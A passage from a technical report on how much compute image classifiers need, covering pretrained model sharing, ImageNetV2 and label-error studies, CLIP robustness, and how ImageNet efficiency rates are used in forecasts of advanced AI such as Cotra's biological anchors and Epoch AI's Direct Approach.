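| ViT-S | 21 million | 87.0% | 8.1 × 10¹⁶ | 0.2 |
| ViT-L | 300 million | 90.2% | 9.2 × 10¹⁷ | 2 |
| ViT-H+ | 840 million | 90.3% | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 5 |
| ViT-7B | 6.7 billion | 90.4% | 1.9 × 10¹⁹ | 40 |

Running the full model over ImageNet once takes 40 times as much compute as training AlexNet. The same pass with the smallest version takes a fifth of AlexNet's training compute, and this version is far more accurate than AlexNet. Meta distilled the smaller versions from the full model, training several at once so that they could share its outputs. For each 256-pixel view, running the full model takes 3,550 GFLOP, and training ViT-S, ViT-B and ViT-L takes about 670 GFLOP in total. Distilling these three separately would have taken 2.7 times as much compute.

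Fine-tuning takes more compute than training a linear classifier. Smith and colleagues used 1,600 TPUv4 core-hours to fine-tune their largest NFNet. That was 1.5 percent of the pretraining time but, by the earlier conversion, at least 300 times the compute used to train AlexNet.

Pretraining can also reduce the number of labelled images needed. Kolesnikov and colleagues reached 76.8 percent accuracy with only ten labelled ImageNet images per class, well above AlexNet's accuracy after training on all 1.2 million images.

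Some tasks need more than a new classifier on top of a pretrained model. *Rapidly deploying on-device eye tracking by distilling visual foundation models* (2026) reports that a linear probe on the 840-million-parameter DINOv3 tracked gaze less accurately than a specialised network with 256,000 parameters. DINOv3 was still a useful starting point, because the researchers could train a DINOv3 network further on the task and distil it into a small one.

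Researchers in other fields repeat the pretraining on their own images. *HERO* (2026) describes a model for microscope images of tissue that uses Gram anchoring, a technique from DINOv3. Its two training stages took about ten days on 32 A100 GPUs, or about 7,700 GPU-hours. Meta trained a separate DINOv3 on satellite images. It estimated forest height better than the general model but did worse on many other satellite tasks, so a second round of pretraining is not always worthwhile.

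### Charging pretraining to one task or many

Let P be the pretraining compute, K the number of tasks that share the model, and A the compute to adapt it to one task. Then

compute per task = P/K + A

If a dedicated network would take S to train, sharing uses less compute when

K > P / (S − A)

and it can never use less if A is larger than S. The table applies this to DINOv3, using a smaller version where that is accurate enough. The last column charges the whole project, which Meta roughly estimates at 9 million GPU-hours, or 146 times the final run. It assumes that the other hours involved as much computation as those of the final run.

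| Dedicated network | Its training compute (FLOP) | DINOv3 version | Tasks needed, final run only | Tasks needed, whole project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-H/14 (88.6%) | 4.3 × 10²¹ | ViT-7B | 35 | 5,200 |
| DeiT (83.1%) | 4 × 10¹⁹ | ViT-L | 3,800 | 550,000 |
| EfficientNet-b0 at AlexNet's accuracy | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ | ViT-S | No number | No number |

The calculation assumes that every task is as demanding as ImageNet, although many have far fewer images. It also leaves out distillation, which would raise the thresholds, and doesn't account for DINOv3's ViT-L being more accurate than DeiT, which strengthens the case for sharing. Dedicated networks have the advantage at inference, since even ViT-S needs about eight times as much compute for a 256-pixel image as AlexNet needed for its smaller input.

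The large pretrained models do not reduce the compute needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy, however their pretraining compute is divided among tasks, because extracting features with ViT-S already takes more compute than training EfficientNet-b0 from scratch. Near 88 percent accuracy, DINOv3 raised the compute needed about 35-fold if all the compute from its final training run is counted toward ImageNet, but lowered it if that compute is divided among more than a few dozen equally demanding tasks.

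A fair comparison with 2012 would apply the same rule to AlexNet, since other researchers soon reused its features for new tasks. The figure usually quoted for AlexNet, 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, counts all of its training compute toward one benchmark. Comparing that figure with DINOv3's adaptation compute alone would exaggerate how much the compute requirement has fallen.

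## Tests on new images and shifted distributions

Most of the accuracies behind the efficiency figures come from one set of 50,000 validation images with public labels. Researchers compared designs on these images for years and kept what scored best, so later networks may be partly fitted to them. A later network could therefore match AlexNet's score with less compute but be worse at recognising objects in new images. The 2012 contest results are less open to this doubt because the organisers withheld the test labels.

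### A second ImageNet test set

For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Almost all the original validation images came from Flickr, so the team searched Flickr for pictures from the year after ImageNet's 2012 release, or two years for labels with too few good pictures. This produced 208,145 candidates. Workers on Mechanical Turk looked at grids of 48 images and ticked those that showed a given object. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who ticked it is its selection frequency.

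The group mixed original validation images into every grid with the new ones, so the selection frequencies for both came from the same workers. For each label, they sorted the original images into five bands of selection frequency and drew ten new images in the same proportions. They also removed near-duplicates and checked every image by hand. The resulting set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 images with an average selection frequency of 0.73, compared with 0.71 for the originals.

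All 64 networks they tested did worse on the new images, by 10 to 14 points of top-1 accuracy. The best fell from 82.9 to 72.2 percent. Its top-5 accuracy fell from 96 to 90 percent, about the level of the 2013 contest winner. Chance can't explain drops of this size, since the sampling error is about one point. For networks, a straight line describes the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

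with both accuracies in percent. If later networks had increasingly fitted the old images, their gains would shrink on new ones. Instead, each point gained on the old set brought slightly more than a point on the new set, and the ranking of the networks hardly changed. Recht and colleagues could not rule out a milder form of overfitting that costs every network about the same number of points.

### Fisher vectors and AlexNet on the new images

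The group also tested three Fisher vector systems, which allows a direct check of the 2012 comparison.

| System | Top-1, old images | Top-1, new images | Top-5, old images | Top-5, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vector, 16 Gaussians | 21.2% | 15.0% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Fisher vector, 64 Gaussians | 28.3% | 19.2% | 49.9% | 37.5% |
| Fisher vector, 256 Gaussians | 35.1% | 24.1% | 55.7% | 42.6% |
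| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 79.1% | 67.4% |

On the new test images, AlexNet's lead over the best Fisher vector system falls from 21.4 to 19.9 points in top-1 accuracy and rises from 23.4 to 24.8 points in top-5, so its advantage is not specific to the old images. But the Fisher vector systems in this comparison are weak. Recht and colleagues found no public program that reproduced the contest results, so they wrote their own, and its top-5 accuracy is 17 points below the published 2012 figure.

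Whether a stronger pipeline would have kept its accuracy depends on whether pipelines and networks follow the same trend. The straight line fits badly over such a wide range, so the group used

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = u × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + v

where accuracies are fractions and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a position on the bell curve to a probability. In an original calculation, the curve that passes through AlexNet and the most accurate network has u = 0.94 and v = −0.30. It predicts 14.5, 19.9 and 25.3 percent for the three Fisher vector systems, all within 1.2 points of the measured values.

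If contest-level pipelines follow the same curve, the Xerox system's top-1 accuracy would fall from 54.3 percent to about 42 percent, and AlexNet's, on the same contest images, from 62.5 to about 50. AlexNet's lead would shrink only from 8.2 to 7.9 points. The Fisher vector results are also evidence against the milder form of overfitting. The group probably tuned its own program on the validation images far less than others had tuned the networks. If that tuning had made the networks lose several points on the new images, the Fisher vectors should have done better than the curve predicts.

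AlexNet's lead over pipelines is uncertain on less familiar kinds of photograph. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) compares networks with simple methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels an image by finding similar training images. Three low-accuracy models came close to the networks' trend on ImageNetV2 and on sketches, but not on ObjectNet, a collection of objects photographed in varied scenes.

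### Why accuracy fell

Recht and colleagues think the new images are slightly harder, and they illustrate the idea with a simple model. Suppose image difficulty τ follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and a classifier with skill s labels an image correctly with probability Φ(s − τ). Its accuracy on the whole set is then

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

Applying Φ⁻¹ to both sides makes the transformed accuracy a linear function of skill on any test set, so the transformed accuracies on two sets fall on a straight line when plotted against each other. A higher μ lowers every classifier's accuracy without changing how the classifiers rank.

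Selection frequency had a large effect on difficulty. The group built two other test sets from the same candidates.

| Test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the old images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Images with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Images with the highest frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The 14-point spread is about as wide as the range of accuracies among nearly all the networks that followed AlexNet.

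*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) identifies a problem with matching images by selection frequency, which a handful of workers can't measure exactly. This could make the new set harder. In an invented example, the true frequency is 0.5 for poor images and 0.8 for good ones. Ten workers will give exactly seven ticks to 12 percent of the poor images and 20 percent of the good ones. If a fifth of the old validation images are poor, then poor images make up 13 percent of those with seven ticks. If four fifths of the Flickr candidates are poor, the share is 70 percent. Matching the number of ticks would then put many more poor images in the new set. The candidates probably did include many poor images, since Recht and colleagues expected only about a tenth to be good enough.

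The dispute is about how closely ImageNetV2 reproduces the original. It gives little support to overfitting, because if biased matching explains much of the drop in accuracy, overfitting explains less of it. Some evidence suggests that the new images are harder mainly for machines. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, cite an experiment in which people were about equally accurate on both sets.

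### Errors in ImageNet's labels

Testing on new photographs can't show whether networks have learned the quirks of ImageNet's labelling process, because the new photographs were labelled in much the same way. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) makes the similar point that the newer ImageNet test sets in general can't fix problems in the labelling scheme.

*Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) kept the validation images but collected new labels, using predictions from varied models as suggestions. On average, annotators preferred the models' predictions to the original labels. Models with higher accuracy on the old labels still tended to have higher accuracy on the new ones, but the correlation was much weaker among recent models. The paper concludes that some of the apparent progress was overfitting to quirks of the labelling process.

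*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough relabelling. Seven trained annotators marked every immediately noticeable ImageNet object in all 50,000 validation images. The study found that about 12 percent of the original labels are wrong, including those on the 3.8 percent of images that show no ImageNet object, and that a third of the images need more than one label.

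The table gives top-1 accuracy on the images that show at least one ImageNet object. With the new labels, a prediction counts as correct if it matches any valid label for the image.

| Model | Old labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 91.3% | 91.4% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 89.8% | 90.5% |
| DINOv3 | 86.5% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5% | 77.6% |

Under the new labels, GPT-5.4, a general model that works with both text and images, gained 5 points, while EVA-02, a specialised image classifier, gained almost nothing. EVA-02 had apparently learned some of the old mistakes. On images whose old label was valid, it can't have scored higher with the old labels than with the new ones. Given that limit, a calculation made for this report from the published results implies that EVA-02 repeated the wrong label on at least 1,370 of the 4,150 wrongly labelled images that show another ImageNet object.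 A third is a high rate, although some of these errors may be confusions between similar species, such as two desert snakes.

Volkov and colleagues did not test AlexNet. At AlexNet's accuracy, most errors are probably real recognition failures, so label quirks should have little effect on how much compute a network needs to match it. Near 90 percent accuracy, a one-point lead could come largely from learning these quirks, and the largest models may use some of their extra compute to learn them.

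Derived test sets have label errors too. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 436 of ImageNetV2's 10,000 labels are wrong. They looked at images on which two very different models agreed with each other but not with the label. Such images were more common in ImageNetV2 than in the original set, and the researchers attribute the excess to wrong labels. If they are right, label errors could explain about 4 points of the drop in accuracy. But two models may also share more mistakes on harder images, which would make the estimate too high.

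Wrong labels are more common in test sets made of images that models get wrong. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), human annotators judged 36 percent of the labels in one such set, ImageNet-Hard, to be wrong.

### Networks with the same ImageNet accuracy

If two networks have the same ImageNet accuracy and also the same accuracy on new images, the ratio of their compute is the same on both tests. If the cheaper one does worse on new images, it needs more training to catch up and the ratio shrinks. Taori and colleagues give the necessary measurements for many networks. They tested 204 models and defined effective robustness as

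effective robustness = accuracy on new images − β(accuracy on old images)

where β is the accuracy that the trend among standard ImageNet networks predicts. They fitted the trend on the log-odds scale.

The trend predicted accuracy almost perfectly on ImageNetV2 and fairly well on ObjectNet. Architecture made little difference once the researchers controlled for ImageNet accuracy. Another test set, ImageNet-A, is not useful for comparing networks at AlexNet's level because it contains only pictures that a ResNet-50 got wrong, and less accurate networks score close to chance on it.

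The table gives effective robustness on ImageNetV2 for AlexNet, several compact networks and some others.

| Network | ImageNet top-1 accuracy | Effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | −0.28 |
| SqueezeNet 1.1 | 58.2% | +0.12 |
| ShuffleNet v2, half width | 60.6% | −0.27 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 69.4% | −0.48 |
| GoogLeNet | 69.8% | +1.01 |
| MobileNet v2 | 71.9% | −0.13 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | −0.77 |
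| ResNet-152, trained on 11,000 labels | 76.2% | +2.09 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 76.5% | −0.79 |

EfficientNet-b0 and ResNet-50 have nearly the same ImageNet accuracy and fall equally far below the trend on ImageNetV2, so the tenfold saving in inference compute that Hernandez and Brown measured between the two models also holds there. The small ShuffleNet falls as far below the trend as AlexNet does.

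ResNet-152 is an exception. It is larger than ResNet-50 and was trained on more data, but it is no more accurate on ImageNet. On ImageNetV2, its accuracy is nearly 3 points higher than expected from the ImageNet scores. The ImageNet comparison therefore overstates how well ResNet-50, which uses less compute, performs relative to ResNet-152.

Differences of about a point often depend as much on a network's training as on its design. Recht and colleagues tested another copy of GoogLeNet with the same ImageNet accuracy, and it was close to the trend instead of a point above it. A version of EfficientNet-b0 trained with altered images has an effective robustness of +0.21, one point higher than the version in the table.

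The top-5 results of Recht and colleagues suggest a small penalty for some compact networks. MobileNet v1 fell from 90.0 to 79.4 percent on the new images, while a VGG-16 fell from 89.8 to 80.5. One copy of NASNet-Mobile, another compact design, fell from 91.6 to 82.2 percent, but a second fell only from 91.7 to 83.4, so the penalty can vary between copies of the same design.

### The 44-fold gain on new images

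No one appears to have repeated the measurement behind the 44-fold figure on a new test set. Taori and colleagues tested fully trained networks, but Hernandez and Brown stopped training EfficientNet-b0 after four epochs, when it matched AlexNet's accuracy. A network stopped that early might lie further from the trend.

The existing results still allow a rough estimate. If EfficientNet-b0 falls d points short of AlexNet on new images, and gaining 1.8 points takes twice the compute, as Erdil and Besiroglu's equation implies for AlexNet, then

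gain on new images = 44 / 2^(d/1.8)

EfficientNet-b0's effective robustness is 0.5 points lower than AlexNet's, which would reduce the gain to about 36. A shortfall of 1 point would reduce the gain to 30, and a shortfall of 2 points would reduce it to 20. The gain would disappear only with a shortfall of nearly 10 points, far more than any difference in the table. The true reduction may be smaller, because accuracy rises quickly in the first few epochs. One more epoch would probably add more than half a point and lower the gain only to 35.

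A proper rerun would need little compute. Someone could train EfficientNet-b0 for several epochs, test it on ImageNetV2 after each one, and note when it reached AlexNet's 67.4 percent top-5 accuracy there. The target has to be lower than the 79.1 percent AlexNet scored on the original images, because matching that on ImageNetV2 is much harder and would require a network that scores about 89 percent on the original images.

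### CLIP and training on other images

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, a family of OpenAI models that learn to match images with text. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with a written description of each label and picks the best match. This is called zero-shot classification, because the model needs no training on ImageNet's labelled images. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and text. The largest transformer version trained for 12 days on 256 V100 GPUs. If the GPUs ran at 30 percent of their peak speed, the training took about 10²² FLOP, or 20,000 times AlexNet's training compute.

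Zero-shot CLIP models are much more accurate on shifted images than the usual trend predicts from their ImageNet accuracy. On seven test sets with natural distribution shifts, they reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on the shifted images by up to 75 percent. In *Accuracy on the Line*, two CLIP models with about 60 percent ImageNet accuracy were above the trend on every shift tested.

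This can change a compute comparison completely. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) gives the trend for networks trained on ImageNet as

log-odds of shifted accuracy = 0.76 × log-odds of ImageNet accuracy − 1.49

where shifted accuracy is an average over several test sets. A network with 76 percent accuracy on ImageNet should therefore score about 35 percent on the shifted images. A hypothetical zero-shot model with the same ImageNet accuracy that closed three quarters of the gap would score about 66 percent. To match that, an ordinary network would need about 94 percent on ImageNet, more than even EVA-02 reaches. Measured on ImageNet, the zero-shot model would be an extravagant use of compute. Measured on the shifted images, its compute-equivalent gain might be infinite, because ordinary networks might never reach its accuracy.

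The advantage seems to come from the training images. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports that models that learned from text were no more robust than models that learned from ordinary labels when the training images were the same. Text helps indirectly by making it easier to train on more varied images, since they don't need consistent labels.

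However, more images do not always lift a network above the trend. Taori and colleagues found that a ResNet-101 trained on JFT's 300 million images was still 0.23 points below it on ImageNetV2. They also trained networks on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet's images, which lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged. Adding images of the same kind therefore seems to move a network along the trend, while more varied images can lift it above. For someone whose photographs differ from ImageNet's, pretraining on varied data may justify the extra compute even when the gain in ImageNet accuracy alone would not.

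## How forecasts of advanced AI use the image recognition record

Forecasters use the ImageNet efficiency measurements to estimate when AI will reach abilities far beyond labelling photographs. Their models usually start with R, the training compute an ability would require with the algorithms of some reference year, and look for the first year in which

physical compute × algorithmic gain since the reference year ≥ R

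The product on the left is effective compute. Forecasters can project physical compute from budgets and chip prices. The algorithmic gain is harder to measure, and around 2020 the main figure available for neural networks was the 44-fold reduction in compute on ImageNet.

### The 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute

Hernandez and Brown combined their ImageNet measurement with an earlier estimate that the compute in the largest AI training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. By 2018 the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen 25-fold (EfficientNet came out only in 2019). Effective compute therefore grew by a factor of

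300,000 × 25 = 7.5 million

Moore's law would account for a factor of 8 over those six years, and the remaining factor of about 37,500 would come from larger budgets and running more processors in parallel. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms contributed a fifth of the total.

The factor of 25 means that a team limited to scaling up 2012 methods would have needed 25 times as much compute to build the leading systems of 2018. Multiplying by 25 is valid only if 2012 methods could have reached 2018 abilities at all, the gain was as large in huge training runs as at AlexNet's modest scale, and it carries over from image recognition to other tasks. The leading systems Hernandez and Brown had in mind played board games or the video game Dota 2, or processed language.

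They made rougher estimates of the gain on some of these tasks.

| Task | Gain | Period | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, at AlexNet's accuracy | 44 | 7 years | 16 months |
| Translation, at the level of a 2014 system | 61 | 3 years | 6 months |
| Go | 8 | 1 year | 4 months |
| Dota 2 | 5 | 2 months | 25 days |

The Go and Dota figures come mostly from single research groups over short periods, so they are weak evidence of a general rate. Hernandez and Brown concluded that their estimate of a 25-fold gain was more likely too low than too high. At the rate for translation, the gain over six years would have been 2¹², or about 4,100-fold, and effective compute would have grown 1.2-billion-fold. They call this part of their paper more speculative than the rest, which is fair because choosing a different task changes the answer 160-fold.

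### Cotra's biological anchors

Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* recounts that in 2020 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety, asked its researcher Ajeya Cotra to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. Cotra estimated the compute required from comparisons with biology, such as the computation a human brain performs, and averaged several of these "anchors". Her median date was in the early 2050s.

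For algorithmic progress, she started from the 16-month halving time on ImageNet. She also considered a 13-month halving time for commercial optimisation software, and a colleague's summary of an older study of six fields, which suggested 13 to 36 months. She then lengthened the halving time for two reasons. Researchers could optimise directly for ImageNet accuracy, but not for the performance of an advanced system that did not yet exist. Such a system might also need progress on several separate problems, such as vision and language, before its total compute requirement halved.

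Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, puts Cotra's resulting rate of algorithmic progress at about 30 percent a year, a halving time of about 32 months, which is twice the ImageNet figure. Epoch AI later estimated 200 percent a year, and the retrospective gives this difference as the main reason Cotra's forecast now looks decades too late. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component of her model.

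In orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year, the rates are 0.11 for Cotra, 0.23 for ImageNet and 0.48 for Epoch AI. Cotra's adjustment to the ImageNet rate accounts for about a third of the gap between Cotra and Epoch AI, and the ImageNet rate itself accounts for the rest. Astral Codex Ten argues that AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target and that progress is faster on hard ones. ImageNet offers little evidence for this, because in Erdil and Besiroglu's fit the time for the required compute to halve barely changes between 60 and 80 percent accuracy. Language may have improved faster than vision, or Epoch AI's estimate may be too high. Gundlach and colleagues estimate about 2.1-fold a year for language models, compared with Epoch AI's threefold.

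The following original calculation shows how much the choice of rate matters. It assumes that effective compute must grow by ten orders of magnitude and that physical compute grows 2.8-fold a year, as the retrospective's figures for Cotra's forecast imply.

| Source of the algorithmic rate | Yearly gain | Halving time | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, after her adjustment | 1.3-fold | 32 months | 18 |
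| ImageNet, Hernandez and Brown | 1.7-fold | 16 months | 15 |
| ImageNet, Erdil and Besiroglu | 2.5-fold | 9 months | 12 |
| Language models, Epoch AI | 3-fold | 8 months | 11 |

By 2022 Cotra had shortened her own forecast to 2040. In 2025 John Crox reran Tom Davidson's later version of her model with Epoch AI's growth rates and got 2030. Astral Codex Ten also cites Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who thought Cotra's forecast was overconfident because she used single values instead of ranges for inputs such as algorithmic efficiency.

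The XPT, a forecasting tournament, also included questions about ImageNet. Participants forecast the factor by which training efficiency on ImageNet would have improved over AlexNet by the end of 2024 and by the end of 2030. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares the halving time implied by the median answers with the one Cotra used for 2025 to 2100. Six years of expected progress on one benchmark is weak evidence about a 75-year rate. OpenAI's table of efficiency records ends in 2019, so it can't be used to resolve the question about 2024 or the one about 2030.

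### Epoch AI's Direct Approach

Epoch AI used Erdil and Besiroglu's ImageNet rate in its 2023 Direct Approach model, which forecasts when developers will be able to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Epoch AI estimated the compute required from a scaling law that relates a language model's error to its size and training data. The requirement is the compute needed to train a language model whose scientific writing is so close to an expert's that a human judge would have to read a very long passage to tell them apart.

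The algorithmic rate is 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, with an 80 percent interval of 0.244 to 0.775. This is the nine-month halving time in other units, since 12 × log₁₀(2) / 0.4 is about 9. Epoch AI multiplies the rate by a "domain transfer" factor, because progress towards transformative AI may be faster or slower than in computer vision. It also caps the total gain at L:

gain after t years = L × (1 − exp(−10^(rt) / L))

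where r is the adjusted yearly rate. The gain grows as 10^(rt) while it is far below L, then levels off.

The values for the transfer factor and the cap come from a poll of Epoch AI's staff. The median transfer factor is about 0.66, which lowers the rate from 0.4 to 0.27 and lengthens the typical halving time to about 14 months, close to the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown measured. The median cap is about 5.2 orders of magnitude, or 160,000-fold.

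Epoch AI revised the baseline rate twice in 2023. It first used an interval of 0.35 to 0.75 orders of magnitude a year, taken from a staff poll. In July it switched to the computer vision estimate of 0.21 to 0.65, and in October to the present interval. The technical appendix still lists a mean of 0.550 and a standard deviation of 0.156, which imply the poll's interval, so these values probably come from the poll. A rate of 0.55 would mean a halving time of under seven months instead of nine.

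With its default settings, Epoch AI's model gives a 57 percent chance of transformative AI by 2030. Epoch AI presents this figure as an extrapolation of trends, not as its researchers' overall view.

Forecasters can now use rates from language models instead. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of threefold a year for pretraining, and 3.5-fold and tenfold a year for all stages of development together. At tenfold a year, effective compute would grow by ten orders of magnitude in about 7 years, compared with 12 years at Erdil and Besiroglu's rate.

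### The objection from changes of method

The ImageNet rates all describe progress among neural networks, so they may give no information about the step from one kind of method to another. A compute requirement calculated for today's methods might not apply to the next kind. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) makes this argument against forecasts like Cotra's in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He writes that the date of human-level AI depends on the available compute, knowledge about how to build minds, and how much compute each level of knowledge requires. Forecasters can plot available compute, but he thinks they know almost nothing about how the requirement falls as knowledge grows.

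Yudkowsky's opening example is Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher who predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would match the brain's processing power by about 2010 and that strong AI would follow. Supercomputers reached Moravec's figure of 10 trillion operations per second in 2008, Yudkowsky notes, but strong AI did not arrive on Moravec's schedule.

Yudkowsky's opening argument concerns brains and supercomputers. Hernandez and Brown make a related point about image recognition when they note that the 44-fold figure omits AlexNet's own gain, and they warn anyone comparing the contributions of hardware and software to remember this. Cotra also distinguishes steady progress from breakthroughs that make a previously impossible requirement feasible, and she uses the ImageNet halving time only for steady progress.

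One reply is that the requirement for current methods is still useful as an upper limit, because developers will change methods only if they find a better one. Epoch AI therefore treats its requirement as a soft upper bound and shifts its estimates downwards, shrinking the distance between each estimate and 10²⁵ FLOP to five sevenths on a logarithmic scale. For example, a requirement of 10³² FLOP becomes 10³⁰. Epoch AI chose the size of this shift by judgement rather than deriving it from past changes of method such as the one in 2012.

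Astral Codex Ten replies that no change of method on the scale Yudkowsky described had happened by 2026, and that improvement since 2020 came from more compute. It still credits him with a sound argument for earlier dates, which was that either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would find something better before the 2050s.

Another possible reply is that a forecaster who tracked compute would not have been far wrong, even when the method changed. In 2012, AlexNet used only roughly 10 to 100 times more compute than the Xerox pipeline, and networks later improved largely through scaling.

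### A hypothetical forecast from 2011

A forecaster in late 2011 trying to predict when a system would reach 83.0 percent top-5 accuracy could have extrapolated from the Xerox pipeline, the best published system. The estimated compute requirement would have ranged from about 10¹⁷ FLOP to infinity, depending on how fast the gains from extra compute shrank. AlexNet reached that accuracy a year later with 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

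The objection is right about the compute requirement. A guess of "one or two orders of magnitude more" would have been correct, but the Fisher vector results gave no reason to prefer it to "never". The reply also compares compute budgets at different accuracies, so it can't show how much compute the old method would have needed to reach 83 percent accuracy.

A forecaster who knew how much compute AlexNet would need could still have predicted the wrong date. At Moore's law rates, growth from the Xerox system's compute to AlexNet's would have taken 8 to 12 years, but it took only one because the Toronto team moved to GPUs. A forecast based on the groups with the most compute, instead of the Xerox group's single server, would have been too early. NEC-UIUC's machines already had enough processing power to train AlexNet, so that forecast would have put the event in 2011 or earlier.

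Scaling explains only part of the later gains. Epoch AI attributes about as much of the progress since AlexNet to algorithms as to compute. Scaling might also have achieved much less without the switch to deep learning, since Fisher vectors may have been near a plateau.

Astral Codex Ten identifies a bend in the trend of training budgets around 2010. Cotra could take the bend into account because she made her forecast after it, unlike someone forecasting in 2009. The bend roughly coincides with the rise of deep learning, so a change of method may affect how much compute developers choose to use as well as how much they need.

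The 2012 case partly supports Yudkowsky's position. The new method probably reached 83 percent accuracy sooner than pipelines would have, but it used more compute than its predecessors. A future change of method could likewise produce an ability sooner but still require a lot of compute.

### How much one transition shows about frequency

The 2012 case gives little information about how often such changes happen. Suppose AlexNet was the only change of method in image recognition from the first ImageNet contest in 2010 to 2026. If changes occur at random at a constant average rate, one event in 16 years gives a 95 percent confidence interval from one change every 3 years to one every 630.

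Selection weakens the evidence further. People discuss AlexNet because it succeeded, and if no such change had happened, they would have picked an example from another field. The relevant probability is therefore the chance of exactly one change given that there was at least one. If m is the expected number of changes in the period,

P(exactly one, given at least one) = m e^(−m) / (1 − e^(−m))

| Expected changes in 16 years | Chance of exactly one | Chance of exactly one, given at least one |
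|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 99.5% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 95% |
| 1 | 37% | 58% |
| 3 | 15% | 16% |
| 5 | 3% | 3% |

If image recognition was selected because it had a change, that single event is evidence only against high rates of change. A rate of one change every 160 years would explain the record about as well as one every 1,600 years. Without this selection, the event would also be evidence against very low rates.

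A better estimate would need to cover many fields, including those where the old method remained the best, as well as new methods that failed. Le and colleagues' 16,000-core network, for example, rarely comes up in these arguments because it was not widely adopted. Researchers would also have to decide in advance what counts as a change of method. Counting the later move from convolutional networks to vision transformers would double the number of changes.

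### Forecasts when gains depend on scale

Cunningham and colleagues question the multiplication behind effective compute. Their analysis concerns current AI development and does not discuss image recognition, but it applies to any forecast that multiplies compute by an algorithmic gain. The usual model is

capability = A × T

where T is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. Researchers seldom observe A directly. They calculate it as capability divided by compute, so any improvement that compute does not explain counts as better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with a deliberately extreme alternative:

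capability = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. If A is 100 and T is 10, capability is 10 × 10 = 100. Better algorithms that raise A to 1,000 change nothing, because there is too little compute to use them. Raising T to 100 increases capability to 10,000. In the usual model, the better algorithms would have increased capability tenfold with no extra compute.

If reality resembles the second model, a forecast that extrapolates past algorithmic gains would overestimate progress once compute stops growing, because capability would stagnate even if researchers, or AI systems doing research, kept finding better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues also give an argument that rapid progress could continue without compute growth. Developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. If compute became scarce,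 they might look for algorithms that use small training runs well.

Their evidence for scale dependence comes from Gundlach and colleagues, and they say it shows "conclusively" that the usual model is wrong. That claim is too strong, because the experiments used very small networks. The evidence from images is also mixed, because the advantage of vision transformers over ResNets did not clearly grow with compute.

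The estimate that effective compute grew 7.5-million-fold could still change greatly if the efficiency gain depends on scale. If the 25-fold efficiency gain had grown with compute as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM did, it would have been about 3,300-fold in the largest training runs of 2018, and effective compute would have grown about a billion-fold.

Cunningham and colleagues also use a rate of algorithmic progress to ask whether AI could speed up its own development without any growth in compute or human labour. Their condition is

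(g_A / g_R) × k × 6.5 > 1

where g_A and g_R are the growth rates of algorithmic efficiency and research effort. The 6.5 is how many points a model gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks, when effective compute grows 2.7-fold. The unknown k is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point. They assume that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so k would have to exceed about 15 percent. Their rough estimate from recent models is 9 percent, which is below the threshold, although they think it is rising.

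The threshold depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. With everything else fixed, it would be 42 percent at 1.5-fold a year, the rate attributed to Gundlach and colleagues for small training runs. At tenfold a year it would be 7 percent, below the estimate of 9 percent. Research effort has probably grown faster than threefold recently, which would raise the threshold.
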